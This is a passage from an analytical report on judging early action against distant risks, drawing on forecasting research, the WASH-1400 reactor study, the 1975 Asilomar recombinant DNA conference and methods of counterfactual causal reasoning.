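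The Chernobyl accident of 1986 is barely relevant to an accident rate for American reactors, because Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a very different design. Sinick suggested that it might show Three Mile Island was no fluke if the two accidents had the same cause, but they did not. Some scientists thought the study understated the danger, as he also reported, but the physicist Harold Lewis and his group, who officially reviewed it in 1978, could not tell whether the stated risks were too high or too low. They objected that the margins of error were much too narrow. The commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, about two months before the Three Mile Island accident.

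The study's findings about the causes of accidents were more useful than its estimate of how often they would happen. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, and operators who misunderstood what was happening cut back the emergency cooling. Sinick warned that anyone can look back through a 21-volume report and find a few successful predictions. That is a fair criticism of the study's remarks on tidal waves, but the importance of small leaks was one of its main findings. A relief valve had also stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, so plant owners had good reason to train operators for this failure, whatever they thought of the figure of 20,000 years.

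### The record of long-range forecasting

Four cases can show how predictions go wrong, but not how often. Muehlhauser, by then working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), searched for studies that had checked large numbers of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned another. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reported that it was difficult to learn much from any of them.

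Many old forecasts are too vague to judge, such as one from 1964 that "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" would exist by 2000. Others are precise, but nobody can now find the figures needed to check them. Forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, so we can't tell whether someone who was right half the time was well calibrated or overconfident. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because the organisers of even the most prominent exercises apparently never checked the results. When one method did better than another, researchers could rarely establish why. Muehlhauser was also unsure how closely any of these forecasts resembled the ones a grantmaker has to make.

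Most studies also didn't compare the forecasts with a simple alternative method. A 1972 forecast on Muehlhauser's list put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000. The true figure was about 370, so the forecast was off by under 3 per cent. But the concentration was already about 327 in 1972, so the forecast overestimated the increase by roughly a quarter. Whether it was a good forecast depends on how accurate a straight-line extension of the earlier trend would have been.

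*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) has since provided better evidence. It scored forecasts that Tetlock collected while researching *Expert Political Judgment*. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

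For each forecast, the researchers squared the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25. The last two columns of the table give the scores of two mechanical rules, one of which used the true frequency of change, which no forecaster could have known.

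| Question | Share that changed | Experts | Non-experts | Always give the true frequency | Always predict no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
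| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The experts did well on nuclear weapons even at 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers in that time, and 9 per cent to those that did not. Non-experts gave 52 and 13 per cent. The experts did no better than non-experts on borders.

The result contradicts the claim that nobody can forecast world politics 25 years ahead, but it gives less reason to trust forecasts of something new. All the positive nuclear cases came from India, which had exploded a device in 1974, and from Pakistan and North Korea, which already had weapons programmes. The experts were therefore judging how far existing processes would go. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they concede that this biased the test in the forecasters'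 favour. They also point out that the nuclear experts thought nuclear war less likely than the other forecasters did. One such war before 2022 would have made the experts the worse forecasters on the question where an error would have done the most harm.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2026) report that simple statistical models are reasonably well calibrated for ten economic variables at 10 and 25 years, meaning that outcomes fall within the stated ranges about as often as they should. In a 2024 version of the paper, they found no model that appeared well calibrated at 50 years. But calibration alone is not enough for a planner. One of the successful models, a random walk, predicts that a quantity will stay where it is, within a range that grows with the square root of time. Its 25-year range is five times as wide as its one-year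 range, and may be too wide to favour one plan over another.

Forecasts of new technology have gone badly wrong over much shorter periods. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. Its report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, covers the first 38 questions to come due. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But both groups overestimated another technology, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The median forecasts for 2024 were 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

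On average, individuals in the tournament did no better than a rule that extended current trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not clearly beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute also hoped to learn whose views on the distant future deserve the most trust, but accuracy on the early questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-run risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that forecasters who are well calibrated on short-term, well-defined questions may be poorly calibrated on distant, vague ones.

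Long-range forecasts deserve some trust when they concern a slow process that is already under way and whose causes people understand. People preparing for a new technology have much less to rely on, so they are better off with plans that would still work if much of the forecast were wrong.

### How accurate a prediction must be

A prediction needs to be accurate only to the extent that an error would change the decision. The value of acting on one can be written as

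$$V=p\,f\,s\,L-C-B$$

where $p$ is the chance of the event, $f$ the chance that the action fits the form the event takes, $s$ the share of the loss that a fitting action averts, $L$ the loss, $C$ the cost and $B$ the expected harm from backfiring. For the couple with the stairs, $p$ is the chance that they will be unable to climb them, and $f$ is the chance that a stairlift will suit whatever disability they turn out to have.

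The reactor study shows that the precision a decision requires can depend on the cost of acting. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion. At the stated rate of one accident per 20,000 years of running a reactor, the expected clean-up cost is $50,000 per reactor each year. At ten times that rate, it is $500,000. Training operators, if it halved the risk, would therefore save $25,000 a year per reactor at the stated rate and $250,000 at the higher one. If the training cost $10,000 a year per reactor, it would be worth buying at either rate, without settling the argument about WASH-1400. If it cost $100,000, it would be worth buying only at the higher rate, so the decision would depend on which rate was right.

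The formula can also show when targeted action beats broad action. Take a loss of 1,000 units and an event with a 30 per cent chance. A targeted plan costs 10, has an expected harm of 8 and averts 40 per cent of the loss if it fits. A broad plan costs 10, has an expected harm of 2 and averts only 5 per cent, but it has a 90 per cent chance of fitting and brings another 20 units of benefit by helping with other problems. Then

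$$V_{\text{targeted}}=120f-18,\qquad V_{\text{broad}}=13.5+20-12=21.5$$

The targeted plan has some value once its fit exceeds 15 per cent, but it is the better use of the money only above 33 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the thresholds vary considerably with the probability of the event.

| Chance of the event | Fit at which targeted action is worth its cost | Fit at which it beats broad action |
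|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 22% |
| 30% | 15% | 33% |
| 10% | 45% | 76% |
| 5% | 90% | Never |

Raising the stakes helps the targeted plan, but only up to a point. As the loss grows, the costs and side benefits matter less, and the required fit falls towards

$$\frac{f_{\text{broad}}\times s_{\text{broad}}}{s_{\text{targeted}}}=\frac{0.9\times0.05}{0.4}\approx 0.11$$

Higher stakes make both plans more valuable, so a targeted plan with less than an 11 per cent chance of fitting is worse than the broad one, however terrible the event. If the harm from backfiring also grows with the stakes, the targeted plan needs an even higher chance of fitting. Claim P, that targeted action on distant events rarely does much good, means that $f$ and $s$ are usually low and $B$ is often high. Someone who accepts P can agree that the event is likely and enormous and still prefer broad action.

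### Acting now or later

Fit is the term that waiting is most likely to improve. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues for waiting in a blog post, *Eventual Futures*, which Sinick quoted when assessing Wiener. According to Hanson, people extend a trend to its extreme, assume little else will change, and recommend what might make sense if the extreme arrived suddenly and soon. But the trend may stop, or other changes may call for a different response by the time the trend matters. It may be best to do nothing until the large effects are close, and some changes are not worth resisting at all.

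The return on savings also makes waiting attractive. Money invested at 4 per cent above inflation more than doubles in twenty years. If the fit of the best available plan triples over the same period, a pound saved today will buy over six times as much expected protection as a pound spent today. This assumes that the event has not happened by then and that money can still buy what people need.

Toby Ord answers part of this argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He agrees that people see distant threats less clearly, so work done close to a threat is usually better aimed. But he argues that some kinds of work are worth more when done early. It is easier to set a field's direction while it is small than to change it later. People who improve their skills early can use them for the rest of their careers. And someone who recruits others early multiplies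 the work the group can do when the threat is near.

Much of this work does not depend on guessing the details of the event, so Hanson's objection applies less to it. Setting a course is the exception, because people can set the wrong one. If chemists in 1900 had founded a movement to improve the climate by burning coal, starting early would have made the damage worse.

Some work also has to be done in a fixed order, and spending more later can't speed it up. A project might have three stages of six years each and prepare for an event that is equally likely to come at any time in the next forty years. Starting now gives a 55 per cent chance of finishing in time, while starting in ten years gives a 30 per cent chance. Leaving aside investment returns, waiting is better only if ten years of learning would raise the chance that the plan fits the event by more than 83 per cent, for example from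 30 per cent to over 55. A plan that already has a 60 per cent chance of fitting can't improve by that much, so its supporters should start at once.

People can often do the slow or cheap parts now and leave the rest until they know more. If the couple are having the house rewired at forty, they can ask the electrician to add a socket at the foot of the stairs. The socket costs very little, can power a vacuum cleaner in the meantime, and leaves them thirty-five years to find out whether they need the lift.

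## What it means for an early action to have made a difference

A precaution can be worth taking even if it turns out to be unnecessary, so Grace judges the success of the Asilomar conference in several ways. She asks whether the biologists achieved their immediate aims, whether they avoided the harm they feared, whether their actions helped, and whether those actions would have helped if the danger had been as great as they feared.

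### From a telephone call to a set of rules

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, phoned Paul Berg at Stanford to object to an experiment. Berg was preparing to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial DNA, and then to put the result into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the second step that autumn.

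*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) gives a detailed history of what followed. Fredrickson was not a neutral observer, since he became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, a few months after the conference. In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's San Francisco laboratory isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA so that pieces from any two organisms will stick together. At a meeting in June 1973, Boyer described what the enzyme could do, and the scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the dangers. The Academy put Berg in charge.

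Berg's committee met for one day in April 1974. In July it asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA from other viruses or to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria pass to one another.

The moratorium lasted until the Asilomar conference of 24 to 27 February 1975, which about 150 scientists attended. Most of the talks were technical. Alexander Capron, a law professor who spoke there, told Michigan Public (2025) that excitement about the research had outweighed concern about its dangers. On the third evening another law professor, Roger Dworkin, frightened the scientists by describing their legal liability if an organism hurt someone.

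The organisers drafted a statement that night, and the participants accepted it the next morning, with four or five voting against. Under the statement, most of the work would resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and a few experiments would have to wait. The precautions included secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the following day. NIH issued full guidelines in 1976 and did not relax them substantially until the end of 1978.

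### How far Asilomar succeeded

The biologists achieved nearly all their immediate aims. Everyone observed the moratorium, although David Baltimore, one of the organisers, had doubted that such a small group could bring one about. The participants endorsed a statement that the organisers had expected them to reject. The weakened bacteria were a partial failure, because the geneticist George Church and his colleagues later found that they could feed on the contents of broken wild *E. coli*, which are plentiful in guts and sewers. Grace warns that we should expect a high success rate here, because she chose which actions to assess in hindsight, based on their importance.

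The harm they feared did not occur. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. But almost nobody now thinks the experiments would have caused an epidemic without the rules, so the rules probably did not prevent one.

Grace calls her last kind of success "counterfactual". To assess it, she keeps the action and supposes that the danger was real. To find out whether an action helped, we instead keep the danger as it was and suppose that nobody acted. A precaution against an imaginary danger can therefore do well on Grace's test even if it changed nothing.

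Grace illustrates her test by supposing that organisms escape about once a month and that precautions halve the rate. If escapes cause only stomach aches, the precautions remove half the problem. If the first escape would destroy civilisation, they delay the disaster by about a month, and the chance of getting through a year without an escape rises only from almost nothing to 0.25 per cent. But if such an escape were likely only once in a thousand years, halving the rate would cut the risk over a decade from about 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, a worthwhile reduction. The same precautions could therefore be nearly useless or very valuable, depending on how often organisms would have escaped without them, and Grace did not investigate that rate.

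She is also unsure whether the biologists would have stopped for longer if the experiments had looked more dangerous. They had already paused once and continued to forbid some experiments. But many were impatient to return to work, and a sizeable minority opposed any restriction on science on principle. The biologists also tended to believe that other people's experiments were risky and their own were safe. Even Pollack said he would probably have explained away his worries if they had threatened his own research.

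Asilomar is weak evidence about action taken decades ahead, because the biologists were dealing with experiments they could already do. Baltimore told Grace that they spent little time on dangers more than five years off. Maxine Singer, another organiser, wrote in 1978 that predicting when science would reach particular goals was "a foolish exercise doomed to failure".

The conference organisers excluded biological weapons, partly because they felt they had no control over them. Grace reports that the Soviet Union later used the new techniques to engineer such weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the international treaty against biological weapons came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference. The treaty did not stop the Soviet programme either.

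### Side effects, and the view from 2025

The best evidence that Asilomar did some good concerns ordinary laboratory safety. Biochemists with no training in handling germs had rushed into the field. They sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth and poured gallons of them down the drain. The new rules forced them to learn safer habits, which also protected them from natural germs that were known to be dangerous.

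Grace thinks the conference may also have prevented regulation, since the United States never passed a federal law on the research. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) shows that local governments did regulate it. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the research for three months and appointed a board of citizens to examine it. The board asked for more safeguards than the NIH guidelines required. By 2024 ninety communities around Boston had their own rules.

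Scheffler argues that these local rules helped biotechnology companies, because investors could see what the public would accept before paying for a building. If so, it's unclear whether preventing regulation benefited even the industry. But the companies also had Harvard and MIT nearby, so we can't tell from the Boston area how much the rules contributed to their growth.

It is also unclear whether Asilomar reduced the pressure for regulation or increased it. According to Berg, the scientists' openness won them public trust. But the conference also publicised the danger, and Fredrickson describes about five years of town meetings, lawsuits and draft bills in Congress. To say that Asilomar averted regulation, we would have to know how much of that pressure would have existed without the conference.

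The anniversary also prompted criticism of scientists regulating themselves. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that this approach, more than any particular rule, is the conference's legacy, and that it may protect scientists' autonomy in the short run but has eventually bred distrust. In February 2025, 300 people met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Their topics included biological weapons, which the 1975 organisers had left out, and artificial intelligence, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*.

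### The but-for test

All these claims about what Asilomar changed compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Lawyers call this the but-for test. An action made a difference to an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without the action. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973. To judge what would have happened without an event, he considered the possible worlds that lack the event but otherwise resemble ours as closely as possible. If the outcome does not occur in those worlds, it depended on the event.

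James Woodward, a philosopher of science, gave an interventionist version in *Making Things Happen* (2003), in which one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second, or at least its probability. An intervention is a change from outside that can affect the outcome only through the suspected cause. Suppose we ask what would have happened without the moratorium, and imagine that Berg's committee never called for one because new experiments had shown the work to be harmless. We have then changed what the scientists knew as well as removed the moratorium, so we can't tell which change affected the outcome. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, express the same idea in a mathematical model. They replace the equation that determines the action with a fixed value and leave the other equations unchanged.

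The but-for test gives odd results when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that it has more than one sufficient cause. A university biologist who broke the NIH guidelines risked losing both a grant and the respect of colleagues. Either risk may have been enough to make biologists comply, since they had observed the moratorium without any threat to their grants. If so, removing only one of the risks would have changed nothing, but removing both might have led many biologists to ignore the rules. We can't find the joint effect of such causes by adding up the effects of removing each one alone, so we have to imagine removing them together.

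In pre-emption, one cause acts first and prevents a backup from acting. Suppose the keeper of a town's floodgate sets out to close it as the river rises, and her deputy sees her go and returns home. If she had stayed in, he would have closed the gate. By the but-for test, then, her setting out made no difference to whether the town flooded, even though she plainly kept the water out.

Lewis dealt with this by looking at each step. Once the deputy has gone home, the town's safety depends on the keeper turning the wheel, and her turning the wheel depends on her having set out. For Lewis, this chain of dependences is enough to make her setting out a cause of the town's safety. The solution fails if the deputy stands beside her, ready to take over at any moment. In 2000, Lewis revised his theory to include effects on when and how an outcome happens.

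The fact that the keeper closed the gate matters to someone deciding whether she deserves thanks, but a town council deciding whether it needs to employ both of them should consider the but-for result. Most of this report's claims about early action concern decisions like the council's, because a funder wants to know what its money would add.

### When someone else would have acted

An action is replaceable if someone else would soon have done much the same. Its effect is then mainly a change of date, and what it achieves depends on what happens in the interval. Suppose a disaster strikes at an average rate of $h$ a year until someone takes a precaution that removes the danger completely, and that other people would take the precaution at an average rate of $r$ a year. If both rates are constant and independent, the chance that the disaster would have come before anyone else acted is

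$$\frac{h}{h+r}$$

If the yearly risk of disaster is 2 per cent and someone else would take two years on average to act, the chance that disaster strikes before they do is about 4 per cent. If they would take twenty years on average, it is about 29 per cent. People who work on a neglected danger are therefore more likely to make a difference than people who start work on a popular one slightly before others, if the dangers are equally real and the work is equally good.

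Others were worried about recombinant DNA before Berg's committee met. In August 1971 Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, was reluctant to share hybrid viruses with laboratories that would not promise to take precautions. NIH set up its own biohazards committee the next year. In September 1972 the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) spent an evening of its Basel workshop discussing the uses and possible hazards of combining DNA. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) says EMBO played a key role in issuing guidelines in both the United States and Europe.

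A possible replacement for an early action counts only if it would still have come forward without that action. The Medical Research Council set up the British working party on the subject to decide how to respond to the Berg committee's report. Without that report, the working party might not have existed, so it may not be further evidence that others would have acted.

The evidence suggests that biologists or their funders would probably have produced some safety rules within a few years anyway. The worldwide moratorium was harder to replace, because it required leading scientists to stop their own promising work and had no precedent. A replacement might also have been a different kind of measure. If Congress had acted first, for example, the rules could have been much harder to relax when the danger failed to appear.

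### The probability of necessity

Historians can rarely be certain what would have happened without an action, so they need a way to express how likely it is to have made the difference. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the probability of necessity for this purpose. Let $x$ mean that someone took the action and $y$ that the outcome occurred. Then

$$PN=\Pr(y \text{ would not have occurred without } x \mid x,y)$$

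For a precaution, $y$ is the absence of a disaster. Write $d_0$ for the risk of disaster without the action and $d_1$ for the risk with it. Tian and Pearl show that two assumptions are enough to calculate the probability of necessity from these risks. The action must never cause a disaster that would not otherwise have happened, and people must not have been more or less likely to take it where the risk was higher. Their formula, applied to a precaution, becomes

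$$PN=\frac{(1-d_1)-(1-d_0)}{1-d_1}=\frac{d_0-d_1}{1-d_1}$$

Suppose a precaution cuts the risk of disaster from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. In 1,000 similar cases, 20 end in disaster despite the precaution, 80 avoid disaster because of it, and 900 would have been safe anyway. Someone who took the precaution and saw no disaster is in one of the last two groups. The chance that the precaution made the difference is therefore 80 in 980, or about 8 per cent, even though it removed four fifths of the risk.

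The result depends heavily on how likely the disaster was to begin with. Each precaution in the table removes four fifths of the risk.

| Risk without the action | Risk with it | Chance that the action made the difference, given no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 2% | 8% |
| 50% | 10% | 44% |
| 90% | 18% | 88% |

Even a precaution that eliminates a 10 per cent risk of disaster has only a 10 per cent chance of having made a difference. Courts often ask whether something more likely than not caused an injury. A precaution can meet that standard only if the disaster was more likely than not to happen without it.

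The same precaution can seem indispensable to people who neglected it and suffered a disaster, but wasteful to people who took it and didn't. If 1,000 people face the 10 per cent risk without the precaution, 100 suffer the disaster, and the precaution would have saved 80 of them. After a disaster, there is therefore an 80 per cent chance that the missing precaution would have prevented it. After a precaution and no disaster, there is only about an 8 per cent chance that the precaution was needed.

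The risk without the action, $d_0$, must also reflect the possibility that someone else would have acted instead. If there was a 75 per cent chance that someone else would have taken the same precaution in time, $d_0$ falls from 10 to 4 per cent, and the chance that this person's action made the difference falls from 8 to about 2 per cent.

### When the simple formula misleads

People usually take more precautions where they face more danger, which breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose that towns on a flood plain have a 50 per cent chance of flooding over fifty years without a wall and 10 per cent with one, while towns in the hills have a 2 per cent chance without one. If all the towns on the plain build walls and none of the hill towns do, the walled towns will flood more often than the unwalled ones. The formula then gives an impossible probability of minus 9 per cent, because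 it compares the plain's 10 per cent with the hills' 2 per cent. Using the plain's own rate of 50 per cent without a wall gives the correct figure for a town there that stayed dry, which is 44 per cent.

Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit in which even a randomised trial is misleading. In the trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given a drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. A naive calculation from these rates gives a 12.5 per cent chance that a patient who died after taking the drug would have lived without it. But when 2,000 patients choose for themselves and half take the drug, 2 takers and 28 others die. Those 28 deaths are 14 per 1,000 of all 2,000 patients, which matches the death rate without the drug in the trial. Everyone who would have died without the drug must therefore be among those who didn't take it. The two takers who died would have lived without it, so the probability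 that the drug was necessary for their deaths is 100 per cent.

The other assumption fails if a precaution can backfire. In the example with risks of 10 and 2 per cent, the precaution might have caused all 20 disasters that occurred with it. It would then have prevented 100 others, and the chance that the precaution was necessary in a safe case would be about 10 per cent instead of 8. The uncertainty grows when the two risks are close together. If the risk is 10 per cent with or without the action, the action may do nothing or may prevent as many disasters as it causes, so the probability of necessity could be anything from zero to 11 per cent. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation (2024)* warns that the assumptions needed to narrow such a range may not hold in practice.

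Historians seldom have 1,000 similar cases from which to estimate the risks, so for most early actions $d_0$ and $d_1$ are judgements based on one episode. The formula makes those judgements explicit without making them accurate.

### A good decision that changed nothing

Before the outcome is known, an action's value depends on how much it is expected to reduce the risk. If a disaster would cost 1,000 units and a precaution costs 10, cutting the risk from 10 to 2 per cent is worth 80 units, or 70 after subtracting the cost of the precaution. Even without the precaution, there is a 90 per cent chance that the disaster won't happen, so the people who buy it will probably find afterwards that they didn't need it.

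This makes successful early action harder to find in the historical record. If twenty precautions were as good as this one and no disaster followed any of them, on average fewer than two would have made the difference, and there would be an 18 per cent chance that none had. A researcher who counted only those that made the difference as successes could conclude that early action hardly ever works, although all twenty were excellent decisions. But a worthless precaution also changes nothing, so its supporters can't defend it merely by saying that good precautions usually look unnecessary. They have to show that the people who took it had good reason to believe in the risk and in the remedy.

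To find out what the Asilomar decision changed, we have to use everything learned since 1975, including the evidence that the danger was close to zero. Fredrickson insists that nobody judging Asilomar should mention that the feared hazards never appeared. He is right if the question is whether the biologists decided well, because they could not have known this at the time.

Experts still disagree about whether the biologists should have known better. Berg later said that they had overestimated the risks, but that without data it was sensible to be cautious. However, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith did present some data at the conference, from experiments suggesting that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. One working group's report also considered how unlikely the strain was to become dangerous, but the debate moved too fast for people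 to absorb this. Scientists did not dismiss that hazard until another meeting in 1977. A seven-month pause to examine a new technique still seems reasonable. The case for keeping strict rules until the end of 1978 is weaker, since the evidence had changed by then.

The historian Susan Wright makes the opposite criticism, that NIH dismantled the controls without adequate knowledge of the hazards (reported in Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). The later absence of accidents does not refute her, because a reckless relaxation of the rules would also have done no harm if the organisms were harmless. A defender of NIH would have to show what its advisers knew about the risks when they relaxed the rules.

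## How to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise

A historian who wants to know whether a precaution prevented a disaster has to estimate how likely the disaster was without it. The historian usually has only one case to study, and so has to imagine one change in the past and work out what would have followed. The German sociologist Max Weber explained in the early 1900s how to do this responsibly.

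Weber took his examples from the historian Eduard Meyer, who thought that if the Persians had beaten the Athenians at Marathon in 490 BC, Greek culture might have developed under the control of priests. Weber considered this more than a guess, because the Persians had supported priesthoods in other countries they ruled. He called such an outcome "objectively possible", meaning that known facts about the situation and general knowledge of how people behave give reason to expect it.

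Meyer's other example was two shots in Berlin in March 1848 that set off street fighting and a revolution. Weber argued that the shots explain very little if the city was already so tense that almost any incident would have started the fighting. He reserved "adequate cause" for something that makes an outcome more likely across a wide range of circumstances.

Fearon (1991) pointed out in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that political scientists routinely test a claim about a cause by imagining a case in which it was absent. They often do this without defending the method. When there are few real cases to compare, people who disagree about which cause mattered most are in effect disagreeing about which imagined history is more plausible.

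In 1996 Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging such histories.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Clarity | State exactly what changes and what follows from it |
| Logical consistency | Make no assumption that conflicts with the change or with another assumption |
| Historical consistency | Alter as few known facts as possible |
| Theoretical consistency | Use connecting steps that agree with well-established theories |
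| Statistical consistency | Use connecting steps that agree with well-established statistical patterns |
| Projectability | Rely on principles that also make testable predictions about real cases |

The criteria about theory are the most disputed. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, considers them unrealistic because political scientists have no established laws from which to derive an alternative history. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, gives theory a central role because without it nothing limits what people can imagine. He allows historians to support each step with a different generalisation if each is well established in its field. This suits early action on technology, where one step may depend on chemistry and the next on how manufacturers behave.

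### From one change to its consequences

Suppose we want to know whether the biologists' call for a moratorium in 1974 brought forward the American safety guidelines of 1976. We first have to state exactly what would have been different. "If Paul Berg's committee had met in April 1974 but published nothing" is much better than "If biologists had been less cautious," which could mean dozens of different histories. We have to state the outcome just as exactly, for example by asking whether NIH would still have issued guidelines by the end of 1976.

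Levy uses the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914 to show how much can depend on the details of a counterfactual. Austria might have responded differently if Gavrilo Princip had missed than if he had killed only the archduke's wife or never fired. But each added detail makes the imagined history less probable, so Levy recommends a moderate amount of detail.

We then look for the smallest change to the past that would produce the antecedent. Princip got his chance because the archduke's car took a wrong turn and stopped in front of him. If the drivers had kept to the planned route, the archduke would probably have survived, and the rest of Europe would have been just as it was. By contrast, making the Soviet Union a democracy in 1945 would require changing decades of its history. If we then imagined that the Cold War never happened, we couldn't tell whether democracy or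 one of the other changes had prevented it. Berg's committee met for only one day, so we can suppose that its members failed to agree on a text and wrote privately to the Academy instead.

When we imagine that someone never acted, how much of the history we must change depends on how close they came to not acting. A refused grant might stop a researcher with a passing interest in a distant danger. To stop someone who would have done the work unpaid, we would have to change their beliefs or character, and then we would no longer know what else they would have done.

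The historian Niall Ferguson would consider only alternatives that people at the time thought about and wrote down. Lebow objects that this excludes accidents, illnesses and impulsive decisions, which provide many of the best small changes. For Levy, the size of a change depends on why people passed over an option. Supposing that they chose it is a small change if they overlooked it because a message went astray, but a large one if they thought it would cost too much.

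The change must also be compatible with everything else the history assumes, which philosophers call cotenability. Richard Nixon narrowly lost the 1960 election, and a history in which he wins and then bombs the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 may fail this requirement. Lebow points out that Nixon, who was more hawkish than Kennedy, might well have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If that had brought down Fidel Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba in which to put missiles.

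In 1964, the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways. He assumed that people would have developed the motor car sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society with the technology to build cars could also have built railways.

Cotenability matters just as much when we suppose that people did take precautions. Some historians have argued that prompt public health measures could have saved many Europeans from the Black Death. According to Lebow, communities would have had to believe that people could affect the spread of disease, and they would have needed the authority to restrict trade over merchants' objections. Neither condition was realistic at the time, so this counterfactual can't show that medieval towns missed an opportunity.

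In the Asilomar case, if we remove the Berg committee's letter, we may have to remove more than the British working party. The letter also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international conference, so we can't assume either would have come about without it.

Next we trace the consequences one step at a time, including how other people would have responded. Ferguson claims that adding 300,000 men to the German army, as a 1913 plan proposed, might have averted the First World War, because a more secure Germany would have been more restrained. Lebow replies that France and Russia would have reacted. If each had added half as many men, their combined increase would have cancelled Germany's.

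Even if the change has the expected effect, later events may cancel that effect. Levy calls these events redirecting counterfactuals. An attack on an American base at Pleiku in February 1965 is often cited as a cause of escalation in Vietnam, but McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon come along. If such attacks came at random, once every two months on average, the chance of a whole year without one would be about 0.2 per cent.

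The effects of a larger change can fade too. The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think the Spanish Armada could have landed an army in 1588 and conquered England. They also think England would soon have freed itself, because Philip II's successor was a much less capable ruler.

Some safety rules would probably have followed even without the letter from Berg's committee, partly because the scientists at the June 1973 meeting had already published their concerns in the journal *Science*. If the United States would otherwise have adopted rules by 1977 or 1978, the letter brought them forward by only a year or two. A historian could test this estimate by finding out what the NIH committee was planning before the letter appeared.

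### Where to stop

The reconstruction stops at the point where we are no longer confident in it. Each added event makes the whole imagined sequence less likely, just as each added step between a prediction and a good effect makes that effect less likely. If each of five events has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance that all five happen is $0.8^5$, or about 33 per cent.

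| Confidence in each link | Three links | Five links | Eight links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 43% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 17% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.4% |

Lebow illustrates the problem with a deliberately far-fetched argument that neither world war would have happened if Mozart had lived to sixty-five. The argument requires Mozart to survive and invent a new style, other artists to copy it, romanticism to lose influence, and that loss to weaken nationalism. Even if each of the five steps had a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all five happening would be only about 3 per cent.

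Such a low figure does not mean that history had to turn out as it did. If Mozart had lived longer, the world might well be very different today, although any particular alternative is improbable. A claim that an outcome would not have occurred is therefore easier to defend than a claim about what would have replaced it.

An outcome can also come about by a route that the historian did not think of. Suppose a five-link chain has a 33 per cent chance of holding, and that the outcome has a 20 per cent chance of happening even if the chain breaks. The outcome's total probability is then

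$$0.33+0.67\times0.20\approx0.46$$

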